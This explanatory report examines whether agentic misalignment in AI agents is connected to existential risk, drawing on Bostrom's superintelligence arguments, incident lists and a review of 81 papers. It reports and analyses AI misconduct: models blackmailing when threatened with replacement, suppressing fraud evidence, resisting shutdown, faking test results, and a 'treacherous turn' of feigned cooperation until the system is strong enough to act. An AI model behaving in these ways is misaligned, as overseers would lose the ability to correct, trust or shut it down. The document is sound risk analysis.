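# Agentic misalignment and existential risk: whether the two concerns can be separated

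## What agentic misalignment and existential risk mean, and how they could be separated

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, with limited human supervision. Agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for and that go against the intentions of the people or companies they work for, which researchers call agentic misalignment. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Reports that an agent lied or resisted shutdown often prompt warnings about existential risk, and critics reply that the warnings do not follow from the reports. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it is about words, because "misalignment" and "catastrophic" are each used in more than one way.

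### AI agents and misalignment

Definitions of an AI agent vary little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries, uses the term for a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight". Most current agents are large language models, which produce text, combined with software that turns some of that text into actions. Controlling the agent therefore often means controlling the text, as Rivasseau points out in *I must delete the evidence* (2026).

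Misalignment is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues define it as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with someone's intentions, which may be those of the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole, depending on the context. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, considers only the designers' intentions and distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. For example, a chess program that loses to mediocre opponents is incompetent rather than misaligned, because it is trying to win, as its designer wanted, but plays badly. On Dung's account, a system has a goal when attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does, so even a chess program can have one. "Trying" has the same modest meaning here, as does "chooses" when an agent "chooses" a harmful action.

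Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes two uses of "misaligned" that are often conflated. Some writers call a system misaligned when its behaviour or objectives depart from a target, such as its user's intentions, whether or not any harm follows. Others call it misaligned because its results were bad. Großmann objects to judging by results, using the example of a hypothetical AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of that time, but if Transformers later severely damaged society, judging by results would make it misaligned in retrospect. He would rather set the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time.

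If every bad result were proof of misalignment, any extinction that AI caused would count as misalignment by definition, and nobody could sensibly ask whether existential risk can be separated from misalignment.

In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined "agentic misalignment" narrowly. They placed models in a fictional company and observed what the models did when they were about to be replaced, or when the company's plans conflicted with their goal. As Rivasseau summarises the definition, a model is agentically misaligned when it acts against the company's interests or human safety under either of these pressures. In the experiments, this behaviour sometimes included blackmail.

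The wider sense drops both conditions. It covers any harmful action that an AI agent chooses, that nobody requested, and that goes against the intentions of those it works for, whatever the trigger. An agent that cheats on an assignment and hides it would qualify, even if nobody had threatened it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, keeps a list of such behaviour, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of them probably from real use. METR leaves out evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, so it would exclude a staged blackmail scenario. The wider sense covers both the listed incidents and staged scenarios. This report uses "agentic misalignment" in the wider sense unless otherwise stated, because arguments for existential risk are not limited to agents under threat.

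Some cases fall just outside even the wide definition. Rivasseau had 16 language models monitor staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to confront the chief executive, and then writes that he is stuck and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive asks the agent to delete everything the man sent that day. Each model was tested ten times, and the models suppressed evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Four models never did, and one of those, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee every time. Rivasseau treats the deletions as a failure of alignment, which is right if the standard is the law or human wellbeing. But the chief executive asked for the harm and the agents obeyed, so the case is closer to misuse.

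Conversely, an action may look like agentic misalignment when it isn't. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may have had benign reasons for a bad action. Investigators therefore have to find out why the model acted as it did, and the right remedy can depend on the answer.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes his 2013 version, which covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Because this definition refers to intelligent life rather than humans specifically, the replacement of people by intelligent machines might not count as extinction, and whether it was a catastrophe would depend on how desirable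 the resulting future was. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which refers explicitly to "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

Dung reduces existential risk from AI to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In the second outcome, people survive but humanity loses control over its own future for good. Disempowerment need not involve any deaths, so it is harder to recognise than extinction and easier to dispute.

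A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. Definitions differ on how large the harm must be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, and gives the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic as examples. Other definitions start far lower, at many deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A risk is existential if humanity could not recover, and the size of the harm matters to this distinction only as far as it affects recovery. Survivors of even the worst pandemic in history could study what went wrong, but Grey and Segerie stress that no one can learn from an existential catastrophe afterward, so only prevention is useful.

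Not everyone makes this distinction. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, use "catastrophic" for both globally devastating harm and threats to human existence. This is reasonable in a review of arguments for both, but a claim about "catastrophic risk from AI" can be true under one paper's definition and unsupported under another's.

### Separation in logic, in evidence and in practice

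A stuck relief valve and a meltdown at a nuclear power station are logically separate, since either can occur without the other. If a valve sticks during a routine test, a meltdown need not follow, because the station may have other ways to relieve the pressure. A meltdown can also happen with every valve working, for instance if a flood cuts the power to the cooling pumps.

The two concerns are separate in evidence to the extent that findings about one don't bear on the other. For example, engineers can learn a lot about the chance of a meltdown from a stuck valve if all the valves came from one faulty batch and the emergency cooling depends on them, but very little if a piece of grit got into that one.

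The two concerns are also separate in practice to the extent that they call for different work and different rules. At a nuclear plant, for example, a crew can replace a faulty valve this week under ordinary maintenance rules, while the containment building and the evacuation plan exist because a meltdown is possible.

With AI, logical separation is the easiest kind to establish, since agents already misbehave and humanity has survived. Bales and colleagues note that AI systems had caused real harm by 2024, including the deaths of pedestrians hit by self-driving cars, but that a catastrophe on the scale they discuss would probably need systems with much greater power to affect the world. Bengio and colleagues say a severe loss of control would require systems with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them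 the access to do so. Agentic misalignment is at most evidence of the propensity. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists four similar conditions, only one of which is misalignment: people build superintelligent systems (systems far better than humans in nearly every area that matters), the systems pursue large-scale goals, those goals are misaligned, and humans lose control of their future as a result.

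AI can also pose an existential risk without agentic misalignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The dilemma is that a misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe by itself, while people could misuse an aligned one to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong thing. He sees the basic danger of superintelligence as the power it would confer and the way it would lower the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. He adds that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and then wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. Grey and Segerie describe other dangers, such as a gradual concentration of power, that do not require any single AI system to behave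 badly.

So neither concern entails the other, and the disagreement is over evidence. The two can still be related, just as a stuck valve matters to reactor safety even though it doesn't entail a meltdown.

Thorstad lays out the inference for one kind of misbehaviour, resistance to shutdown. The first step is the observation that some leading systems now resist shutdown in some situations. The second is a forecast that, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will do so as well. The third is the claim that some of those future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad expects few people to dispute the first two steps, but he finds the third poorly supported, partly because a leading experiment on the subject gave the models a task in which no significant harm was at stake. A system that continues a harmless task after a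 shutdown warning may or may not continue when the result would be human extinction, and many goals it could have would count against continuing.

Dung infers more from small cases because he looks at how they come about. He argues that misalignment in systems of 2023 was hard to detect, predict and remedy, did not depend on one particular design, and was the default result of machine learning. If that is right, misalignment has a general cause. He also argues that more capable systems would be harder to align and would do more damage when misaligned. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) gives some support to the opposite suspicion, that present misbehaviour has its own causes. The classic arguments were about machines with arbitrary and barely comprehensible goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Language models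 are not like that, though they carry other risks.

Deciding between these readings requires knowing what causes unintended behaviour, and little is known about that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, where formal reporting systems collect data on accidents and near-misses so that investigators can trace their root causes. A near-miss with a known cause is good evidence about the accident it could have become. But for AI, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it was unclear whether known cases of unintended behaviour foreshadow anything that would contribute to a loss of control.

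Existing kinds of AI could also matter to humanity's survival without resembling a future superintelligence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways in which they could affect existential risks that researchers had already traced to other sources.

Whether the two concerns can be separated in practice depends as much on the drawbacks of safety measures as on the facts. Thorstad argues that the technical methods proposed to make agents accept shutdown carry a high "safety tax", a loss in how well the agents perform. A company worried only about an office assistant overstepping its instructions might reasonably reject that loss, while someone who puts the chance of extinction at a few per cent might accept it. Other safety work is hard to assign to just one of the concerns. Monitoring the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, one of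 the measures that Bengio and colleagues describe, could catch a petty fraud and might also catch the start of something much worse.

### Three assumptions and three positions

Arguments that lead from a misbehaving agent to the end of human control tend to rely on some or all of three assumptions:

- Intelligence is one quantity, and having more of it brings more power.
- Humanity can be treated as one party, with interests that an AI system can serve or oppose.
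- Small failures grow into global ones.

Bostrom argues openly for much of what the step requires, but Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) complain that a large part of the later literature leaves its assumptions unstated. Critics also dispute the assumption about humanity. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), for example, points to wars and trade disputes as signs that humanity is not a coherent decision-maker. We can therefore ask of any argument, experiment, incident, research agenda or law that brings agentic misalignment and existential risk together which of the three assumptions it needs and which kind of separation it allows.

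Views on how the two concerns relate fall roughly into three groups. Some people, like Dung, hold that they are the same problem at different scales, and that it gets worse as systems become more capable. Others treat them as separate problems. Bareis and colleagues lean this way when they call for attention to shift from the worst imaginable consequences to how AI is embedded in society now. A third group considers the concerns distinct but thinks that evidence about one informs the other. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* takes this approach. It lists misalignment and existential consequences as separate claims, then assesses how far the evidence on misalignment and power-seeking supports the concern about existential risk.

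## Bostrom's argument from a misaligned superintelligence to existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that a misaligned AI system could end humanity's future. He gave most of it in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book, and in 2013 he published a separate moral argument that reducing even a small chance of that outcome should be a priority. His main argument is about a superintelligence, so several of its steps have no counterpart in reports about office agents that lie or cheat.

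### Superintelligence and its goals

The argument begins with the claim that machines can become far more intelligent than people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) saw no natural stopping point at the human level. He pointed out that humans owe their position to fairly minor changes in the size and organisation of the brain. He also quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom did not commit to a date. He noted that since the 1940s forecasters had often put human-level machines about twenty years away, but he thought the prospect deserved serious study even if its probability was only moderately small. By August 2026, he was describing superintelligence on his website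 as "presumably not very far off".

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or lose interest in a stupid goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal", where a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His most famous example is a machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), Bostrom devised this example to expose mistakes in how people imagine superintelligence, such as picturing it as an especially clever human.

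The thesis depends on what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition doesn't cover which ends are worth having. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Many people would call him irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and planning is what would make a machine effective. Bostrom can also grant that some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because a machine might plan superbly without being able to understand those truths fully.

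The thesis is hard to refute, partly because of how Bostrom defines intelligence, and critics dispute whether that definition captures what intelligence is. The thesis implies only that a paperclip-maximising superintelligence is possible. To argue that a bad goal is likely, Bostrom adds that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build into a machine than human values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, but it fits today's language models poorly, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing and nobody has to spell out a goal for them. The difficulty with these models is that developers can see how a model behaves but can't easily tell which goal, if any, lies behind the behaviour.

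### Why a paperclip machine would not stay in its factory

A machine that wants only paperclips might still be harmless if it kept to its factory. The instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's reason for thinking that it might not. He holds that certain intermediate aims would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five, which apply to the paperclip machine as follows:

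- Self-preservation: the machine makes no paperclips after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it places no value on its own existence.
- Keeping its goal: if engineers gave it the goal of making staples instead, there would be fewer paperclips. Bostrom considers this aim more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better plans for making paperclips.
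- Better technology: more efficient methods turn the same steel and energy into more paperclips.
- Resources: almost any matter can go into paperclips, or into factories and defences for them. People might be a threat to the plan, Bostrom remarks in a footnote, and "they certainly constitute physical resources".

Bostrom gives exceptions to most of these instrumental goals. An agent might change its own goal so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or pass up knowledge that isn't worth the effort of acquiring. He doubts that a limited goal would offer much protection. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, provided that checking had no relevant downside and nothing else served its goal better.

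The most important exception is that expansion may not benefit agents that compete with others of similar power. Bostrom writes that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates their reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Later critics have questioned more generally how much power-seeking the thesis predicts. Even on Bostrom's account, a machine with a reason to seize the world's resources will try only if it expects to succeed. He imagines a machine that cooperates with people while that yields the most digits of pi, and turns on them when destroying them would yield more.

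### Speed, dominance and concealment

Bostrom next explains how a machine could get into that position. In the 2014 book, he expresses the speed of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve further. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort increases with its ability, so improvement accelerates unless recalcitrance increases just as quickly.

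A fast rise could let one project get far ahead before others caught up. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. A paperclip machine with this advantage could simply take the steel it needed, whereas one with many equals would have to buy the steel, or fight for it and perhaps lose. Nobody could undo the result of such a takeover, which would make the catastrophe existential. Orthogonality and convergence don't show that a superintelligence would have this power, so *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a seminar outline of the book, lists as a separate premise that it could bring any resource on earth, including humans, under its control.

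Bostrom's later observations make this premise seem less certain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he wrote that it was unclear which AI developer was ahead and that any lead was a few months. He also allowed that superintelligence might arrive through many gradual advances, with no single moment of launch. A lead of a few months could still be decisive if abilities rose steeply enough. If they rose more slowly, several developers would have comparable systems throughout, and showing how those systems could jointly cause a catastrophe would require a different argument.

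*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book, describes how people could fail to notice and stop a dangerous system in time. Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless trucks sometimes crash and military drones sometimes fire at civilians. Each improvement in the machines' intelligence makes these accidents rarer, so the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a new, more general system in a closed environment, find it cooperative and release it. But the system cooperated only because it was weak, and once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. A paperclip machine would behave well during testing because doing so would lead to the most paperclips.

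The treacherous turn doesn't require a machine to preserve itself. A machine might let its builders shut it down, or even malfunction in a way that reassured them, if it expected them to give its successor a similar goal. The turn can also happen without a long deception. Bostrom describes a machine with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. It gives him helpful answers and earns him money until it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Until then it isn't deceiving anyone, so even a perfect test for deception wouldn't reveal the danger.

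### What an ordinary harmful agent does not need

A software agent can fake a test result so that its task will count as finished. To do this it needs some skill, access to the files and a tendency that its developers didn't intend, but not superintelligence, a fast rise in ability or a decisive strategic advantage. Explaining the behavior doesn't require the orthogonality thesis either, since anyone can observe that a capable system has an unintended tendency. The thesis matters for systems far more intelligent than people, which nobody has been able to observe. Instrumental convergence may play a part if the agent fakes the result as a means to some further goal, but a habit that training happened to reward would produce the same behavior. The agent can also lie about what it did without planning to wait until it is stronger.

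Bostrom's paperclip machine might never have faked anything. In his story, accidents become rarer right up to the catastrophe, so he isn't arguing that small failures build up into a large one.

The two concerns are logically distinct, but evidence of agentic misalignment can support parts of Bostrom's argument. An incident with an agent can show that training produces goals or tendencies that developers did not intend, and sometimes that a system will resort to one of the convergent means, such as avoiding shutdown. But incidents such as agents faking test results, however numerous, cannot establish how fast AI will improve or whether one system will get far ahead of the others. Those questions require evidence about AI research and competition between developers.

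The treacherous turn makes the evidence harder to interpret. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, treats it separately from Bostrom's basic case for doom, and expects critics to challenge some of his reasoning about the default outcome. When someone applies the idea to every AI system, it is fair to worry that no record of behaviour could count against the argument, since bad behaviour would confirm the danger and good behaviour might be a trick. But in its deceptive form, the treacherous turn requires a system with a goal that extends beyond the test, enough understanding to see that honesty would lead to correction, and some prospect of becoming powerful later. Researchers can look for each of these separately. An agent that cheats clumsily in front of its testers gives them reason to suspect an unintended goal, but also some reason to doubt that it is patient or skilful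 enough for a treacherous turn.

### The value of future lives

Bostrom argues separately for how much an existential catastrophe would matter. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he takes up Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second would also prevent all future generations from existing.

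Bostrom turns this into a calculation, and he states the moral assumptions behind it. Lives usually have significant positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and the value of a life does not depend on when it happens or on whether the person already exists. He then supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people. With lives of about a century each, this gives:

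10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Now suppose that some measure reduces the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

So a reduction in existential risk too small to measure would be worth as much as a hundred million lives. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it ignores space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including computer minds raises the estimate of future lives to at least 10⁵², each of ordinary length. He concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should generally try to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule he calls "maxipok". He presents it as a rule of thumb because people also have other moral aims.

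Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of this kind are inflated. They could be inflated because they count the whole of the next billion years as the benefit of preventing a catastrophe now, which is right only if humanity also survives all the later dangers. If the chance of extinction were a steady 10 per cent per century, humanity could expect to last about ten more centuries. At a billion people per century, that is 10¹⁰ lives, and lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would be worth about a hundred lives instead of a hundred million.

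Bostrom gives reasons to expect the danger to fall once civilisation is technologically mature. Colonies in space would survive a disaster on one planet, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and people would have superintelligent advice. The first reason doesn't apply to the estimate of 10¹⁶, which assumes that everyone stays on Earth. People would have superintelligent advice only if someone had already built a superintelligence safely.

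People who reject the calculation can still think extinction exceptionally bad. Bostrom mentions the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Bostrom also suggests that people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These views support making prevention a priority, though they don't assign a tiny reduction in risk a specific value, such as 10⁸ lives.

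The size of the stakes has sometimes made the link between agentic misalignment and extinction seem stronger than it is. On Bostrom's arithmetic, any safeguard that reduced the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ would be enormously valuable, whether it was designed for office agents or for something else. But the arithmetic can't show that a particular safeguard would reduce the risk by that much, which depends on the earlier steps of the argument about goals, speed and dominance.

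### Counting only people now alive

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaces the premise that future lives count as much as present ones with a person-affecting stance, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He argues that for these people, developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because they will all die fairly soon without it.

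He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, he calculates, they could expect about 1,400 years. When x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

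This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed medical benefits. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be about 33 per cent.

Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. His formula then gives a best wait of about nine years, which would lower the risk to about 19 per cent. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best wait would be about eight months. He also considers diminishing returns from extra years of life, safety tests, and faster safety research once the system exists. In many of these versions, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

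The 2013 premise would lead to very different advice. If a year's delay reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and 10¹⁶ future lives were at stake, the delay would save an expected 10¹⁴ lives. About 62 million people would die of all causes during that year, at the rate of 170,000 a day that Bostrom cites, so the expected benefit would be more than a million times the loss. The same delay is much harder to justify if only people now alive count. Bostrom's model turns their 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5 per cent annual risk of death, which is well above the actual death rate today. On that assumption, the one-point reduction would make up for the people who died waiting and missed the 1,400 years only if the initial risk were well above half.

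None of this shows that Bostrom has abandoned his earlier view. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading guide to the 2014 book, already includes the point that a person-affecting perspective favours speed. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had originally planned to analyse the impersonal perspective too, but had left it for future work that "might never get done". Replying to a critic of the posted version, he wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", only that it might be one component of a more plausible view. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, also on his website, he considers whether the preferences of a wider "cosmic host" might create norms that matter for AI development. That would extend moral concern beyond humanity instead of restricting it to people now alive.

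The paper still drew strong criticism from the statistician Olle Haggstrom, who in *Full speed ahead* reads it as an argument for accelerating AI development, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom states that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. But he also summarizes their practical implication as moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence, and many readers will remember that better than the assumptions behind it.

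The paper also separates misalignment from extinction more clearly than the paperclip story does. The 97 per cent threshold applies to the probability that AI kills everyone. Bostrom notes that the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher, plausibly even 100 per cent on his assumptions, because such a system is far from certain to kill all humans. By his own 2013 definition, though, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe.

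### How openly Bostrom makes the three assumptions

Bostrom states and defends the assumption that intelligence is one quantity. In his 2012 paper, he plots intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and explains why he leaves out moral insight. He also concedes that a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains, so the single axis is a simplification.

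Bostrom's case that intelligence brings power relies a good deal on a comparison with animals. Oxford University Press's summary of *Superintelligence* suggests that if machine brains surpassed human brains as ours surpass those of other animals, machines "could become as powerful relative to us" as we are to animals. The publisher's description gives the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. But human power over gorillas does not come from individual intelligence alone. Bostrom himself describes how people accumulated knowledge over generations, and how farming led to denser populations in which ideas spread and individuals could specialise. A superintelligence might reproduce all of this with many copies of itself, but it would need computers, energy and time, and people would initially control the supply of all three.

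Bostrom's assumption that failures grow into global ones is conditional. A bad goal leads to catastrophe if a system's abilities rise fast enough, it gets a decisive lead and no rival can check it. He had good reason to hedge, since *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) still called superintelligent AI a "speculative prospect". Anyone who infers a global catastrophe directly from an agent's misconduct leaves out Bostrom's conditions.

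Bostrom's argument assumes, mostly without saying so, that humanity can be treated as one party. In the 2013 paper, he defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life and adds up the value of all its members' lives, without asking who would decide on its behalf. The assumption matters little when the outcome is extinction, since everyone alive would die. It matters more when what is lost is "desirable" development, because people disagree about what is desirable. Bostrom recognizes part of this difficulty. He imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for, and warns that people might choose badly even if they all agreed on a wish. He does not discuss in that passage how they would come to agree.

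The divisions are clearer in the 2026 paper, where Bostrom describes conflicts of interest over when to launch superintelligence. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so other things being equal they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. The best launch date for the average person could therefore come too late for a dying patient while still exposing a healthy child to too much risk.

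## A review of 81 papers and the charge of unstated assumptions

Bostrom states most of the assumptions that his argument needs. Three researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers to find out how far the academic literature on existential risk from AI does the same. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that they found many bold claims with little support. If they are right, many warnings that an out-of-control AI system could end humanity depend on assumptions that those papers don't defend.

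### What the reviewers did and found

On 27 September 2024, the reviewers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases that universities use to judge the quality of research. They looked for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. The search produced 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. After reading the abstracts they kept 110, and they dropped another 29 during close reading, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper with these questions in mind:

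- How do the authors define AI and risk, and how do they connect AI to existential risk?
- How do they treat time, probability and plausibility?
- Which material, institutional, economic and social conditions do they discuss?

Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people. The Turing test, chess and Go recur as milestones, which makes progress look like a contest that humans are losing. A considerable share also tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. Harvey, for example, expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues object that writers tend to assume such states without showing how more computation would produce them. The objection is fair for those papers, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom, who leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

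Calculated dates and probabilities are also common. Dung argues in a 2024 paper that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and Turchin puts the chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years at 5 per cent. The reviewers think such numbers make their authors seem objective and imply that somebody must act. That may be so, but a forecast with a number is also much easier to prove wrong than a warning of "serious danger".

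The review found that almost none of the papers discuss the conditions under which people develop AI, such as investment, politics and the supply of chips and data. Among the few exceptions, Thorstad points to physical limits on making transistors smaller, and Leggett compares an out-of-control AI with corporations that pursue returns on capital.

Bareis and colleagues report these results in words such as "many" and "almost no", without counts, so a reader can't tell whether "many" means 20 papers or 60. They did publish the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), which would let someone else make those counts.

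They recommend asking several questions about any argument of this kind. Does it infer general ability from games and benchmarks? Does its subject change from AI to artificial general intelligence? Who owns the infrastructure, and would the author gain from the attention? They accept speculation but want it to start from known constraints, such as disputes over chips or the costs of climate change. They want policymakers to look first at how AI is embedded in society now.

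They also conclude that existential-risk scenarios are better described as "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. The review doesn't support that conclusion. A badly argued paper can still be right, and papers that ignore the supply of chips leave open whether a shortage would prevent a catastrophe.

### What lies outside the review

Bareis and colleagues chose indexed articles because they expected them to be well argued, and they acknowledge that critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere. Many proponents of existential risk also publish elsewhere. Bostrom's 2014 book was not eligible, although the reviewers name him as a prominent reference in the papers they read. The review therefore covered many papers that rely on an argument and few of the works that make it. An author who cites Bostrom for the orthogonality thesis is open about assuming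 it, even without defending it.

The search was done before the 2025 experiments in which AI agents resorted to blackmail, so the review can't show how well researchers have interpreted them. The search terms also didn't include "misalignment", so a technical paper about misbehaving agents would appear only if it also discussed existential risk, catastrophe or rogue AI. The review did include Dung's 2023 paper, which addresses the link between the two concerns by arguing explicitly from present cases of misalignment to future ones. The reviewers quote its list of abilities that a dangerous system would need, but they don't discuss that argument.

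Some of the people most worried about extinction share part of this complaint. The Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute are reviewing accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, as part of *Solving the Right Problem*. They warn that researchers and policymakers may be working with "different or unexamined" accounts. Chomanski, Prunkl and their co-authors note that scepticism about existential risk has also had little rigorous treatment in academic journals.

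### Unstated assumptions and disputed ones

Most of the review's complaints fit under the three assumptions about intelligence, humanity and scale, though Bareis and colleagues don't sort them this way. Defining AI by its rivalry with people assumes that both can be ranked on a single measure of intelligence and that humanity is one side in a contest. Leaving out companies, governments and chips makes it easy to move from the failure of one system to consequences for the whole world. The calculated dates and probabilities fit under none of the three because they concern how confident a forecaster should be.

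Critics often conflate the complaint that an assumption is unstated with the complaint that it is doubtful. An author can fix an unstated assumption by stating it, but has to defend a doubtful one. Some cases fall in between because the assumption is stated but not defended. *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to think AI alignment is lethally difficult, takes orthogonality and instrumental convergence for granted and says that anyone unconvinced of them needs a different introduction.

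### Whether "intelligence" means one thing

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more precise objection. They reduce the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: people may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2: any level of intelligence can accompany any goal.
- Conclusion: superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

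They think each premise is true on some reading, but that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the broad human kind but more of it, and in premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goal a system has. If the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" don't imply that rivers have something that lends money.

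The obvious way to repair the argument is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is instrumental intelligence, Go programs already have superhuman skill of this kind, and they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that a bribe might work better than a good move. Müller and Cannon imagine such a program, AlphaGo+++, and ask why it could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances but not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

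Suppose instead that both premises are about general intelligence. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a system that far surpassed people in almost every kind of thinking should be able to as well. Premise 2 would then need new support. A defender could say that there is nothing to reflect on because no goal is better than any other. Müller and Cannon reply that defenders would have to state and justify this relativism, and have done neither.

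In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing people is bad, since people can, but he doubts that it would conclude that killing is bad. He reasons that intelligence helps a system avoid false beliefs. For a machine that values only Go victories, it is false that killing everyone has negative utility, as long as the deaths don't reduce its number of victories.

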